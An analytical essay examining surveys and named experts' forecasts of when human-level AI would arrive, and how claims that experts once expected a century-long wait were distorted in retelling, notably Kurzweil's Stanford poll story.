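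A bigger source of confusion is whether a forecast is stated as a date or as a number of years away. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* described the forecast for tasks as about eight years shorter than in 2016, because the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37. The forecast date was only two years earlier, 2059 instead of 2061. Both descriptions are correct, but a reader who hears "eight years shorter" may think researchers had substantially revised their views. The wait would have shortened by six years even if they had kept their 2016 date.

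### Why occupations come so much later than tasks

If occupations are made up of tasks, full automation of labor should come at about the same time as HLMI, or even before it. But respondents' forecasts put it 77 years after HLMI in the 2016 survey, 104 years after in the 2022 survey and 69 years after in the 2023 survey.

The commentary *AI Impacts Survey* asks whether respondents really expected to have AI that does everything better than people and then leave it mostly unused for generations. Probably very few did. Different groups gave the early and late dates, so the survey does not show that any individual believed both.

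Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes. The HLMI question includes the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and the FAOL question does not. A researcher who feared a war or a collapse in funding might therefore give a later date for occupations.

The fixed-years answers allow a rough check of this idea. On average, respondents gave HLMI a 55% chance within 40 years and FAOL a 25% chance within 50 years. If the two milestones are really the same and the questions differ only in the assumption about disruption, the 25% must be at least 55% multiplied by the chance that science carries on undisturbed. That chance would then be at most about 45%, so the average researcher would have to think a major disruption more likely than not. Some surely worry about disruption, but that worry seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

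The questions before FAOL may matter more. Respondents first say when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an existing occupation that they think will be among the last to be automated. They reach the main question just after thinking about the hardest case they could come up with. People who get the HLMI question aren't asked about occupations first, and they can answer a question about "every task" without picturing any particular one. AI Impacts could test this by giving some respondents the list of occupations before the HLMI question.

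Another suggestion is that people think of physical work when they hear "occupations" but not when they hear "tasks", which is plausible because robots have lagged behind software. But the occupations that respondents named as likely to be among the last automated don't support it very well. Computer and mathematical work received the most answers, 91, followed by the sciences with 77. The rest of the top five were healthcare, management, and arts and media. Healthcare includes surgery and other work with the hands, but no manual trade such as construction or repair made the list. People who put FAOL late because of slow robotics would presumably have named electricians more often than mathematicians.

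The last suggestion is that respondents took FAOL to mean that employers had actually automated all jobs, even though the question tells them to "think feasibility, not adoption". In the RAND report, Sarma and colleagues make this mistake when they write that full automation of labor "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". Language models drafted most of that report, and human researchers checked it. If people whose work is to compare forecasts can miss the instruction, a researcher hurrying through a survey can miss it too.

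Adoption and the warm-up questions look like the better explanations, and they could easily work together. A respondent who has just imagined the last surgeon being replaced may well be thinking about hospitals and regulators as well as machines. But nobody has isolated either effect, so there is no good reason yet to treat either the date for tasks or the date for occupations as what researchers really believed and the other as a mistake.

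### The long standstill and the drop in 2023

Between 2016 and 2022 the forecast for tasks barely moved, and a separate survey from late 2019 produced a similar one. Baobao Zhang and colleagues questioned machine-learning researchers and published the results as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The researchers they had not contacted before gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060.

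That date is almost the same as the ESPAI's, but the definition was easier to meet. Zhang and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do almost all (more than 90%) of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, whereas the ESPAI's definition covers every task. An easier milestone would normally have an earlier date, so the 2019 respondents, if anything, expected slightly slower progress than those of 2016.

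Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had taken part in 2016. In 2016, this group's combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2062. In 2019, that date was 2076, so the wait had grown from 46 years to 57. The group was small and the change was not statistically significant, so it could be noise. Still, these are the only results that follow the same individuals over time, and they show no sign that researchers were moving toward earlier dates before 2020.

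The change came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, fourteen months apart. The 50% year moved from 2060 to 2047 for tasks and from 2164 to 2116 for occupations. In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4, and Google and Anthropic released rival chatbots. The survey had no question about why respondents chose their dates, so the link to these products is an inference, though a natural one.

A change in who answered does not seem to explain a shift this large. The 2023 round had nearly four times as many respondents and drew on six venues instead of two, so Grace and colleagues looked separately at people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the only venues in the earlier rounds. Where they checked, this group's opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. The question format does not explain the drop either. Even the fixed-years respondents, who always give later dates, put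 HLMI 34 years away in 2023, compared with the 2022 forecast of 37 years for both formats together. For occupations, the researchers tested the fixed-probabilities answers for significance and found that chance was an unlikely explanation (p = 0.005).

The rest of the questionnaire moved much less. Both rounds asked about the same 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. The dates moved earlier for 21 of these and later for 11, and the average change was one year. Part of the contrast is simple arithmetic. Most of these tasks already had a 50% year less than ten years away, so they could not have moved thirteen years closer. But the wait for HLMI fell by about a third, and an average change of one year is a smaller share even of a ten-year wait. Researchers seem to have changed their minds more about the distant goal than about the steps toward it. (Some of the steps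 later proved to be badly misjudged. In 2023 respondents put an even chance of AI solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics 27 years away, and it took about three.)

The early end of the forecast also moved little. In 2016 the combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025, and in 2023 it gave the same chance by 2027. The year by which it gave a 50% chance moved fourteen years earlier. Researchers in 2016 already saw some chance that machines would soon do everything. The main change was in how long researchers thought it would take if it did not happen soon.

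### Disagreement between regions and between individuals

Researchers' forecasts in 2016 differed widely depending on where they had studied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that those who had been undergraduates in Asia saw an even chance of HLMI within 30 years (by 2046), while those who had been undergraduates in North America saw an even chance within 74 years (by 2090).

Someone who worked mainly with American researchers in the mid-2010s could fairly recall that colleagues thought human-level AI was most of a century away, even when the question was about tasks. Someone who worked in Beijing or Seoul would remember something quite different. The published figure of 45 years would surprise both of them, though each would be right about their own colleagues.

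By 2023 the difference appeared to be much smaller. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Some of the narrowing may come from how the researchers grouped people, since they compared Asia with North America in 2016 and with all other regions combined in 2023. Grace and colleagues also found in 2023 that neither respondents' time in the field nor their number of citations made a significant difference to the dates they gave.

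Individuals differ far more than regions do. In the fixed-probabilities format, the middle 70% of respondents in 2023 gave answers that ranged from 7 to 50 years for an even chance of HLMI (2030 to 2073). For FAOL, the range was 20 to 200 years. After Adamczewski pooled both questions, the middle half of respondents' probabilities for full automation by 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%.

Some of this spread comes from the wording and format, so it overstates how much researchers disagree. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion unstable rather than divided. The narrow band that Grace and colleagues draw around their aggregate curve shows how precisely the survey measured the average, not how much experts agree. It became narrower in 2023 only because more people took part.

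Researchers may not realize how widely their colleagues' views vary. In the 2023 survey, only 10% of respondents said they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, while 44% said "not much". People who assume that most of their colleagues roughly agree with them will later give unreliable accounts of what "everyone" in the field believed.

### The researchers who did not reply

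About 85% of the people AI Impacts reached in 2023 did not take part. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently. The comment is about forecasts of risk, but it applies to dates too, because researchers who find talk of human-level AI silly may also be more likely to delete the invitation.

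AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that a response rate of 15% is ordinary for a survey of this size. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, but predicted only about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 got 4%. These comparisons show that the ESPAI's response rate was no worse than that of comparable surveys, but not that the people who didn't respond agreed with those who did.

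The stronger part of the reply is that if the survey's subject had put many people off, more of them should have left once they saw it. The invitation did not mention risk. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and they could see no more than the first three pages. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

This is a good reply to the worry about risk, but a weaker one to the worry about dates. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress", which doesn't hint at human extinction, but a researcher who thinks such forecasts are worthless could have stopped reading there. AI Impacts knows of a few people who refused because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that such people might make up about 10% of non-respondents, but AI Impacts thinks that figure is too high.

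Even that figure would not support the claim about a century. If a tenth of the non-respondents gave HLMI no chance of ever arriving and the rest resembled the respondents, those doubters would make up about 8.5% of everyone AI Impacts contacted, and the mean probability for 2047 would fall from 50% to about 46%. The slope of the aggregate curve suggests that the 50% year would then move later by less than about ten years. For it to move past 2123, the non-respondents would have to be far more sceptical as a group than the respondents, and there is no evidence that they were.

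Only one clear imbalance in who responded affects the dates, and it made the overall forecast slightly later. People who had studied in Asia expected HLMI sooner, but they were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited. Non-response also cannot explain the gap between tasks and occupations, because the survey randomly assigned respondents to one question or the other after they had opened it.

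## What named researchers said on the record

Surveys keep their respondents anonymous, so they can't show what any particular researcher believed. In June 2017 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum asked ten well-known people, "When will we have computers as capable as the brain?" and printed their answers in *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017).

| Panellist | Background | Answer | A century or more? |
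|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hanson | Economist | Within a century or so with brain emulation, two to four centuries without | Only without emulation |
| Martine Rothblatt | Founder of a movement for enhancing humans through technology | In the 21st century | No |
| Ruchir Puri | Chief architect of IBM's Watson | A while yet | No date |
| Ray Kurzweil | Futurist | By 2029 | No |
| Carver Mead | Emeritus professor at Caltech | Nothing on timing | No date |
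| Nick Bostrom | Philosopher | A small number of decades "seems credible" | No |
| Rodney Brooks | Roboticist | Well over 100 years, maybe many hundred | Yes |
| Gary Marcus | Psychologist | 20 to 50 years | No |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | Neural-network researcher | Soon | No |

Five of these nine people gave answers of less than a century, the longest being Rothblatt's, at up to 83 years. Only Brooks unconditionally predicted a wait of more than a century. Even if Henry Markram, the neuroscientist missing from the table, agreed with Brooks, that would make two out of ten.

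Hanson's forecast depended on whether brain emulation came first, which means copying the structure of a real brain in software instead of working out how to design a mind. His longer figure, "two to four centuries", is close to the 180 to 380 years he calculated from his survey. He did not say how likely he thought emulation was, so his answer has no single 50% year, and quoting only the longer figure leaves out half of the forecast.

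Some of the short answers are also narrower than they seem. Marcus was talking about machines that read, understand and reason about new situations as fluently as people. Schmidhuber said the price of computing falls tenfold about every five years, and concluded that cheap devices would soon have the raw computing power of a brain. Bostrom also expected hardware to catch up before too long, but thought progress in algorithms was harder to predict.

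Brooks reworded the question before answering it. His "well over 100 years" was for computers or robots "recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as humans". For machines as intelligent and conscious as dogs, he said maybe 50 to 100 years. Including consciousness may have pushed his dates later, as it may have for the voters at AI@50. Crowder (2017), describing the panel for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that same month, put the answer "maybe many hundred years" beside the magazine's question about capable computers, without Brooks's rewording.

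### Brooks and the year 2200

A second answer from Brooks shows that consciousness was not his only reason for expecting a long wait. In 2018 the futurist Martin Ford asked him and 22 other people for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing. The question did not mention consciousness, and Brooks chose 2200 (Ford, *Architects of Intelligence*, 2018). Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018) contrasted this with Kurzweil's forecast of 2029. Brooks thought machines would be about as smart as a mouse by 2029.

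In May 2019, Brooks wrote in *AGI Has Been Delayed* that he was an outlier in Ford's group, wished he had given the later date of 2300, and now used that year in his talks. He argued that AGI cannot arrive before fully self-driving cars, because a machine with human-level abilities could drive as well as a person can. Chris Urmson, who had once led Google's self-driving project, expected driverless cars to join the roads slowly over the next 30 to 50 years. Brooks concluded that AGI must be at least that far off, and he thought it was much further because driving is such a small part of human intelligence.

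The first step is sound if AGI includes physical skills, but the second is weaker. A reader cited other remarks in which Urmson predicted small deployments within five years, then a gradual spread over 30 to 50 years. Brooks answered that the early cars would work only in limited areas, and that cars able to drive anywhere were still decades away. But if Urmson meant the time needed to replace the cars on the road, his figure describes adoption and doesn't limit how soon the ability could exist. Even if Brooks read him correctly, the argument only rules out AGI before some point between 2049 and 2069. The remaining two centuries and more come from Brooks's own judgement of how much harder the rest of intelligence is.

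Still, Brooks made a real forecast. He named a year, put his name to it, and repeated the view under at least two definitions. Many quotations people cite as evidence of distant dates are either dismissals of worry about AI or refusals to forecast.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known dismissal in an interview in early 2015. (Robohub's repost of *The case against killer robots* is dated 27 February 2015.) According to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, when the interviewer asked whether he foresaw sentient AI in 40 years, Ng replied that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms and ideas, and the interviewer remarked that this did not answer the question.

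Ng then explained why he did not work on the risks of superintelligent machines. He compared preventing AI from turning evil to fighting overpopulation on Mars, which might become a serious problem in hundreds of years, once people had settled there. A little later he said that some AI might turn evil "maybe hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands of years from now", but that he did not know. He also mentioned hundreds of years when he said that computers might one day be creative.

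Ng spoke of "hundreds of years" three times, about a crowded Mars, evil AI and creative computers, but never gave a date for human-level AI. A listener could reasonably conclude that he thought human-level AI was far away, but he might have expected a capable machine within fifty years and an evil one much later or never, since he saw no path from current software to anything that would turn evil.

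Ng used the comparison again at a symposium on the effects of machine learning, where he moved the overpopulation from Mars to Alpha Centauri. The Future of Life Institute, whose members had helped organize the event, quoted his original remark as being about worrying over "general AI". Higginbotham (2016) reports in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng applied the comparison to "killer robots" instead at a San Francisco conference in March 2016. That short version includes no number of years.

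Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, also dismissed the worry, but his remark sounds more like a forecast. He told The New Yorker for its 2015 profile of Bostrom, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, that it was ridiculous to discuss such things so early because "A.I. is eons away". "Eons" literally means much longer than a century, but Feigenbaum was explaining why he found the discussion pointless, and nobody had asked him to name a year. The remark is therefore good evidence that he thought AI was remote, but not of when he expected it to arrive.

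Oren Etzioni was even less specific in the same article. He said that no responsible person expected anything remotely like AI within five to ten years, and that most computer scientists would see no reason why it shouldn't happen "in a million years", a range that includes nearly every forecast anyone has made.

How much people worry about AI is a poor guide to when they expect it. Rothblatt expected human-level computers this century and had no qualms about them, reasoning that people would select the friendly ones. Brooks had no qualms either, but because he thought the machines were too far off for anyone to say anything sensible about them. In *When Will Science Achieve AI*, an article about his interviews, Ford divided most of the researchers into those who dismissed the danger of superintelligence outright, which implies nothing about timing, and those who thought AGI was too distant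 for work on the problem to be useful.

### What Hinton and Bengio had said before 2023

At a Royal Society conference in London in 2015, a reporter from The New Yorker heard Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, tell Nick Bostrom that he did not expect AI for decades. "No sooner than 2070," Hinton said, adding that he was in the camp that is "hopeless". When Bostrom asked what he meant, Hinton explained that he thought governments would use AI to terrorize people.

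Hinton's date was a minimum, 55 years away, and he attached no probability or definition to it, so he may have expected AI in 2075 or in 2200. Three years later, Ford asked him to be more exact. Hinton rejected the idea of a single general-purpose machine like the android in Star Trek, and thought that general reasoning would take "quite a long time". Ford then asked when a machine could pass for human in a two-hour conversation. Hinton saw a reasonable chance of this in 10 to 100 years, and a very small chance before the end of the next decade. He also thought that some other disaster, such as nuclear war or an engineered virus, might well wipe out humanity within the century.

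In 2023, after leaving Google, Hinton said of his earlier view, "I thought it was 30 to 50 years or even longer away." He made the remark to the New York Times, and Popular Science repeated it in *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. He did not say when he had held this view. If he held it in 2018, 30 to 50 years means 2048 to 2068, near the middle of the range he gave Ford. If he held it in 2015, it means 2045 to 2065, slightly before the earliest date he gave Bostrom, though "or even longer" allows for later dates.

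Hinton therefore remembered his earlier view fairly accurately. If anything, he remembered being less sceptical than he had sounded in 2015, so he does not seem to have exaggerated his change of mind. He also recalled that most people had thought smarter-than-human machines were "way off", but he gave no number. Neither his old statements nor his recollection supports the claim that he expected such machines to take a century.

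In 2018, Ford asked Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, for his best guess of when AGI would arrive. Bengio answered, "It's useless to guess a date because we have no clue." He would say only that it would not happen in the next few years. He compared the work to climbing a hill and seeing more hills behind it, with no way to tell how many there were.

In the same interview, Bengio dismissed the fear of superintelligent AI that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had expressed. He called such scenarios "science fiction as far as I'm concerned", though he added that things might be different in a few decades. Someone could easily combine the two answers to present Bengio as thinking AGI was a century away, even though he had declined to say so and left open the possibility of major change within decades. Because he refused to give a number, the 2018 interview can't confirm any later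 account, including his own, of how many decades away he thought AGI was.

### Two forecasts with probabilities

A few researchers gave more exact estimates. The New Yorker reported in 2015 that Richard Sutton, a widely cited Canadian computer scientist, gave AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 10% chance of never arriving. The year by which he thought AI had a 50% chance of arriving must be later than 2030, but it could be 2040 or a century away. Even a researcher who thought AI might never arrive could therefore see a substantial chance of it within fifteen years.

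Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, gave enough detail to work out the year by which he thought human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving. Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, a blog post from December 2009, reports that he expected it around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. When Legg repeated the forecast at the end of 2011, he explained that he was using a log-normal distribution, a curve with a long tail of late dates. 2025 was the single most likely year and 2028 was the mean, rather than the ends of a range. He assumed that nothing like a nuclear war would intervene.

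Legg's log-normal forecast puts his 50% year at about 2027. Counted from 2011, his most likely wait was 14 years and his mean wait was 17. The median wait in a log-normal distribution is the cube root of the most likely wait times the mean wait squared, and the cube root of 14 × 17 × 17 is about 15.9 years.

Legg has said that he had held this view since 1999. If so, at least one future leader of the field expected human-level AI within 30 years when, according to the advertisement for Kurzweil's talk, experts expected it to take 100. But the 1999 date relies on Legg's memory, and he was not yet an eminent expert. People quote his forecast today partly because he became famous and partly because it looks good. Other students may have written down dates in 1999 that nobody has had reason to look up.

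Legg's more recent forecast has almost the same date, but it is for "minimal AGI", meaning an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He gives this a 50% chance by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. He expects full AGI, which would include exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after that. His old forecast was for "roughly human level" AGI. If that meant minimal AGI, his date has hardly changed in more than fifteen years, but if it meant full AGI, his date is now a few years later.

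### The guesses in Ford's book

The best evidence that prominent people expected a wait of a century comes from *Architects of Intelligence*. Between February and August 2018, Ford interviewed 23 researchers and entrepreneurs, among them Hinton, Bengio, Ng, Brooks, Kurzweil, Marcus, Bostrom and Etzioni. He asked for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of advanced AI, and five declined to give one. Of the 18 who answered, only Kurzweil, whose year was the earliest, and Brooks, whose year was the latest, let Ford publish their answers under their names.

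The other guesses were 2036, 2038, 2040, 2068 (three people), 2080, 2088, 2098 (two), 2118 (three), 2168 (two) and 2188. Seven of the 18 guesses, including Brooks's, were at least 100 years away. Three of those seven were exactly 100 years away, and ten of the 18 were exactly 50, 80, 100 or 150 years away. Because so many of the numbers were round, "100 years" may have meant little more than "a very long time".

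The mean was 2099, and the median, which Ford did not report, was 2093. Brooks correctly suspected that his answer had skewed the average a little. Without it, the mean would have been about 2093, and if he had said 2300, it would have been about 2105. All of these dates were close to, but less than, a century away.

They are also much later than the survey results. Ford noted that most other surveys had produced dates between 2040 and 2050, and nobody in his group chose a year from 2041 to 2067. His group's median wait was 75 years, compared with 50 years for the broadest milestone in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey the same summer, and 45 years for tasks in the 2016 ESPAI.

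Eminence alone does not seem to explain the difference. The most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey had a median of 2050, and citation counts made no significant difference to the dates in the 2023 ESPAI. How Ford asked may have mattered more. He raised the question during long conversations about the obstacles to AGI, which may have pushed the dates later, as the ESPAI's warm-up questions about occupations may do. He also largely let each person decide what "human-level AI" meant. But Ford chose the 18 people himself, and with so few, chance could account for much of the gap.

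### How many said a century or more

Thirty-one people are on the record. Ford interviewed 23 of them, some of whom also gave their views elsewhere. The other eight are Hanson, Rothblatt, Puri, Mead, Schmidhuber, Feigenbaum, Sutton and Legg.

Seven of the 31 (Brooks and six whom Ford does not name) put a 50% chance of advanced AI at least a century away. Fourteen gave a date less than a century away, if Schmidhuber's "soon" counts as one. The other ten gave no date or an answer that fits neither group, such as Hanson's conditional forecast.

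A more generous count could also include Hanson's forecast without emulation, Feigenbaum's "eons" and Ng's "maybe hundreds of years". The total would then be ten, or nine if Ng was also one of the six people who gave Ford such a date anonymously.

Either way, that is less than a third of the group. Of the 31, only Brooks gave, under his own name, a year a century or more away for when advanced AI would have a 50% chance of having arrived.

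## How polls and quotations change when they are retold

Ray Kurzweil often tells a story about a Stanford conference where AI experts heard his forecast of human-level machines by 2029 and answered that it would take a hundred years. If several hundred experts really said so around 2000, that would be stronger evidence that experts once thought it would take a century than anything in the surveys since 2006. But Kurzweil has told the story in several ways, and no account from the time seems to mention a poll.

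An early version appears in Worth's *The Evolution Revolution*, the transcript of a panel discussion. The transcript is undated but seems to date from November 2016, because Kurzweil mentions that Barack Obama will soon leave office and the moderator says that Google has just shipped its Home speaker. Kurzweil said that his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* had predicted that computers would have the full range of human intelligence by 2029. He said that Stanford held a conference on this claim "and we took a poll", in which the consensus of AI experts was "hundreds of years, if ever", and 25% thought it would never happen.

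By March 2023, Kurzweil's figure had changed from hundreds of years to one hundred. In a talk that month, he said that 80% of the people who came had thought it would take 100 years, and added, "They keep polling people." The transcript is in *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of his talks on the website LifeArchitect.ai.

In The Guardian of 6 July 2023, this remark became a claim about an annual poll. For *Five ways AI could improve the world*, Rose (2023) asked Kurzweil and other AI researchers for their best-case scenarios. Kurzweil replied that experts from all over the world had expected a computer to pass the Turing test in 100 years, not 30, and that "this poll has been taken every year since 1999". The Guardian Weekly reprinted the passage on 14 July in *AI Utopia or dystopia?* (Rose, 2023), which set the hopeful scenarios beside the worst ones.

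A year later, Kurzweil gave another account on the radio, in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024). The table lists these versions and three more from the LifeArchitect.ai transcripts.

| Date | Where | Who answered | Their answer | Added detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably November 2016 | Panel discussion (Worth) | AI experts | Hundreds of years, if ever | 25% said never |
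| March 2023 | Talk in Los Angeles | The people who came | 80% said 100 years | "They keep polling people" |
| July 2023 | The Guardian (Rose) | Experts from all over the world | Mostly 100 years | A poll every year since 1999 |
| Summer 2023 | AI for Good summit | AI experts from around the world | 80% expected it, in 100 years | The consensus is now 2029 |
| June 2024 | Science Friday | About a thousand people | 100 years on average, several hundred for some | Nobody said within 30 years |
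| October 2024 | Podcast | Several hundred people | 80% said 100 years | Geoffrey Hinton was one of them |
| March 2025 | Talk in Barcelona | Several hundred AI experts | About 80% expected it, in 100 years | The conference was in 2000 |

The percentages don't quite fit together, because if 25% said "never", at most 75% can have expected human-level AI at any date. The "about 80%" must be a loose memory or a different count. Kurzweil does not seem to have been simply exaggerating, since "hundreds of years, if ever" would make his critics look more mistaken than "a hundred years" does. Other details did change in his favour, though. In the later versions, the audience is international and includes a future Nobel laureate, and nobody else in it expects AI as early as he does.

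He has also given two different accounts of what happened after the poll. In 2016 he said that the consensus had fallen to 50 years by the AI@50 conference in 2006. In the poll taken there, four-fifths of the voters chose "more than 50 years" or "never", so 50 years was closer to a minimum than a consensus. In summer 2023 he told the AI for Good summit that the experts' answer had stayed at about 100 years and had fallen only recently.

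There is no sign that the annual poll existed. A conference held in 2000 could not have started a series in 1999, and the ESPAI began only in 2016. In the summer of 2023, the most recent ESPAI forecast was an even chance that machines could do every task by 2060, so 2029 was not the consensus.

### What happened at Stanford

The conference was probably "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?", a symposium held on 1 April 2000. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organized it, and several Stanford departments and research centres sponsored it, according to an announcement preserved by the Doug Engelbart Institute. The symposium discussed two books from 1999, one by Kurzweil and one by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

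Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* lists nine participants, including Hofstadter, Kurzweil and Moravec. The other six were Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems; John Holland and John Koza, who worked on programs that evolve solutions to problems; the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle; the astronomer Frank Drake; and Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine. Hinton was not a speaker. He could have been in the audience, but none of the accounts from 2000 mentions him.

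Kurzweil's "several hundred" is about right for the size of the crowd, but they were not several hundred AI experts. Zero Powers (2000), in *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100?*, passed on an invitation showing that the event, held on a Saturday afternoon, was free and open to the public. One man who drove 250 miles to attend put the crowd at 700 to 800 in an account written four days later, in Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000). A follow-up page, Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000), includes a message from another member of the audience, who thought people should meditate instead of building robots.

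The follow-up page also has Craig Kaplan's notes from the day on each speaker. Neither his notes nor the longer report mentions a poll. Both give a lot of space to the dangers of new technology, and particularly to Joy's proposal to stop developing the most dangerous kinds, which Moravec and Merkle argued against. The afternoon was not mainly about when human-level AI would arrive.

That doesn't rule out a poll. The organizers had set aside the final third of the programme, about an hour and a half, for audience participation, and somebody may have asked for a show of hands that neither writer thought worth mentioning. The symposium's recording went online later that year, and the panel session would be the obvious part to check. Without a record of the poll, the only evidence for it is Kurzweil's memory, sixteen or more years later.

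If there was a show of hands, the hundred years may have come from the event's title, which asked whether robots would replace humanity by 2100, then a century away. A vote on that question would have produced a yes or a no about 2100, and someone could easily remember either answer as "a hundred years". This is a guess, but it would also explain how a question about replacing humanity became one about the Turing test and later one about AGI, a term few people used in 2000.

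One part of the story conflicts with Moravec's talk that day. Kurzweil told his audience in Barcelona that he was the only person who expected human-level AI by 2029, and told the podcast that no one at the time was saying 30 years. But Moravec forecast something similar, according to the transcript in organism.earth's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* He described four generations of household robots. The first, perhaps by 2010, would be about as capable as a lizard, and the second, maybe ten years later, would learn like a mouse. The third would rehearse its actions in a simulated world, and the fourth would be able to reason.

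Moravec expected this to take "thirty, forty years even", and said all the speakers had been talking about roughly that time scale. If each generation took ten years, the fourth would arrive around 2040, about a decade after Kurzweil's date and about six decades before the supposed consensus. Moravec probably overstated the speakers' agreement. Holland, for example, doubted that software was improving at anything like the pace of hardware, according to Kaplan's notes. Still, at least one well-known roboticist on stage with Kurzweil gave a similar forecast.

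Hofstadter had not picked the speakers to represent the field, either. He told the audience that he had stacked the panel, and the Ceptual Institute's reporter understood him to want speakers who took machine minds seriously. If a quarter of those polled said "never", most of that quarter must have been in the audience.

Hinton's vote is also doubtful. Kurzweil says that Hinton had said 100 years and now admits that the answer was more like 30. But in his 2023 interview, Hinton gave up an estimate of "30 to 50 years or even longer". Kurzweil may have combined that interview with his memory of the symposium.

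Other people have since repeated the story without saying that it comes from Kurzweil. An article in Worth, apparently from 2026, states as fact that a Stanford conference met to evaluate his claim and reached a consensus of a hundred years. According to the same article, Kurzweil recalled that the controversy in 1999 was over whether AGI would happen at all, which is hard to reconcile with 80% of the experts agreeing that it would. The notice for Kurzweil's 2024 talk at MIT Technology Review keeps only "experts" and "100 years" from the story, leaving out Stanford, the conference and the poll.

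### A hundred years for Go

Another hundred-year forecast is better documented, because a newspaper printed it at the time and named its source. On 29 July 1997, less than three months after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, George Johnson reported in the New York Times Piet Hut's forecast that computers might need a hundred years or longer to beat people at the board game Go. Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton who enjoyed the game, pointed out that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months.

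That was a fair description of how weak the programs of 1997 were, but a forecast also depends on how fast they were improving. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, less than nineteen years later.

People who built game-playing machines had given much earlier dates. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, wrote in IEEE Spectrum in 2007 that a Go machine of world-champion standard was possible within ten years. He was right about the date, but he expected success to come from the kind of massive search that had worked in chess. AlphaGo instead combined search with neural networks that had learned which moves and positions were promising.

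In May 2014 Alan Levinovitz of Wired asked Rémi Coulom when a machine would beat a professional at Go without a handicap. Coulom, whose program Crazy Stone had just beaten one with a head start of four stones, said maybe ten years, and added that he didn't like to make predictions. Nick Bostrom reached a similar figure that year in *Superintelligence* by assuming that programs would keep gaining about one rank a year.

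Both forecasts pointed to about 2024, so AlphaGo arrived some eight years early. In January 2016, in the paper that announced AlphaGo's first victory over a professional, DeepMind's researchers described the feat as one people had thought "at least a decade away". Coulom's "maybe ten years" was a rough guess, and "at least" would turn it into a minimum. Counting the decade from 2016 instead of 2014 also adds two years to the surprise. (The researchers may have had other people's forecasts in mind as well.)

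AlphaGo did beat most forecasts, and an error of eight years is large for a ten-year forecast. But Hut was an astronomer, and using his remark to show what AI experts expected makes their error look like about eighty years.

### The 8,590 predictions

ZME Science wrote that "just a decade ago" many researchers believed AGI was a century away. This claim should be easier to trace, because ZME was covering 8,590 predictions that the technology research firm AIMultiple had compiled from surveys of scientists and other forecasts. But according to that compilation, scientists expected AGI around 2060 before large language models appeared.

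The year 2060 is 45 years after 2015, less than half of what ZME reported, so the compilation does not support the sentence. It closely matches the 2016 ESPAI's date for tasks, 2061.

There is no way to tell whether the century came from the same survey's date for occupations or was a writer's way of saying "a very long time". Readers would naturally assume that a statement in an article about 8,590 predictions was one of the findings, and the large number makes the statement look better supported than it is.

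A compilation like AIMultiple's is also at least one step away from what the experts said. The surveys it compiles used different definitions of advanced AI and questioned different kinds of people. Giving a single date for "scientists" hides those differences even before journalists report it.

### How much each change matters

The same few changes recur in these cases, and the most common is that retellings leave out the question people were asked. Kurzweil's poll has been described in different retellings as a poll about the full range of human intelligence, the Turing test and AGI, and retellings of Rodney Brooks's answer also omit consciousness. Leaving out the question can produce a large error, because answers in the 2016 ESPAI differed by 77 years depending on whether the question was about tasks or occupations.

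Retelling can also reduce a range of answers or probabilities to one number. Quoting the 90% year from Walsh's AI authors instead of their 50% year, without giving the probability, makes them sound 48 years more sceptical. Kurzweil said on the radio that some people had answered several hundred years, but most of his accounts mention only a hundred.

The largest errors come from treating one person's forecast as the view of a whole field. Brooks's date of 2200 was 107 years later than the median in Ford's group, and Hut, an astrophysicist who plays Go, was not in the field. This is also the easiest mistake to make honestly, because a striking forecast from a named person is more quotable than a median, and a reporter may write "experts" only to shorten a sentence.

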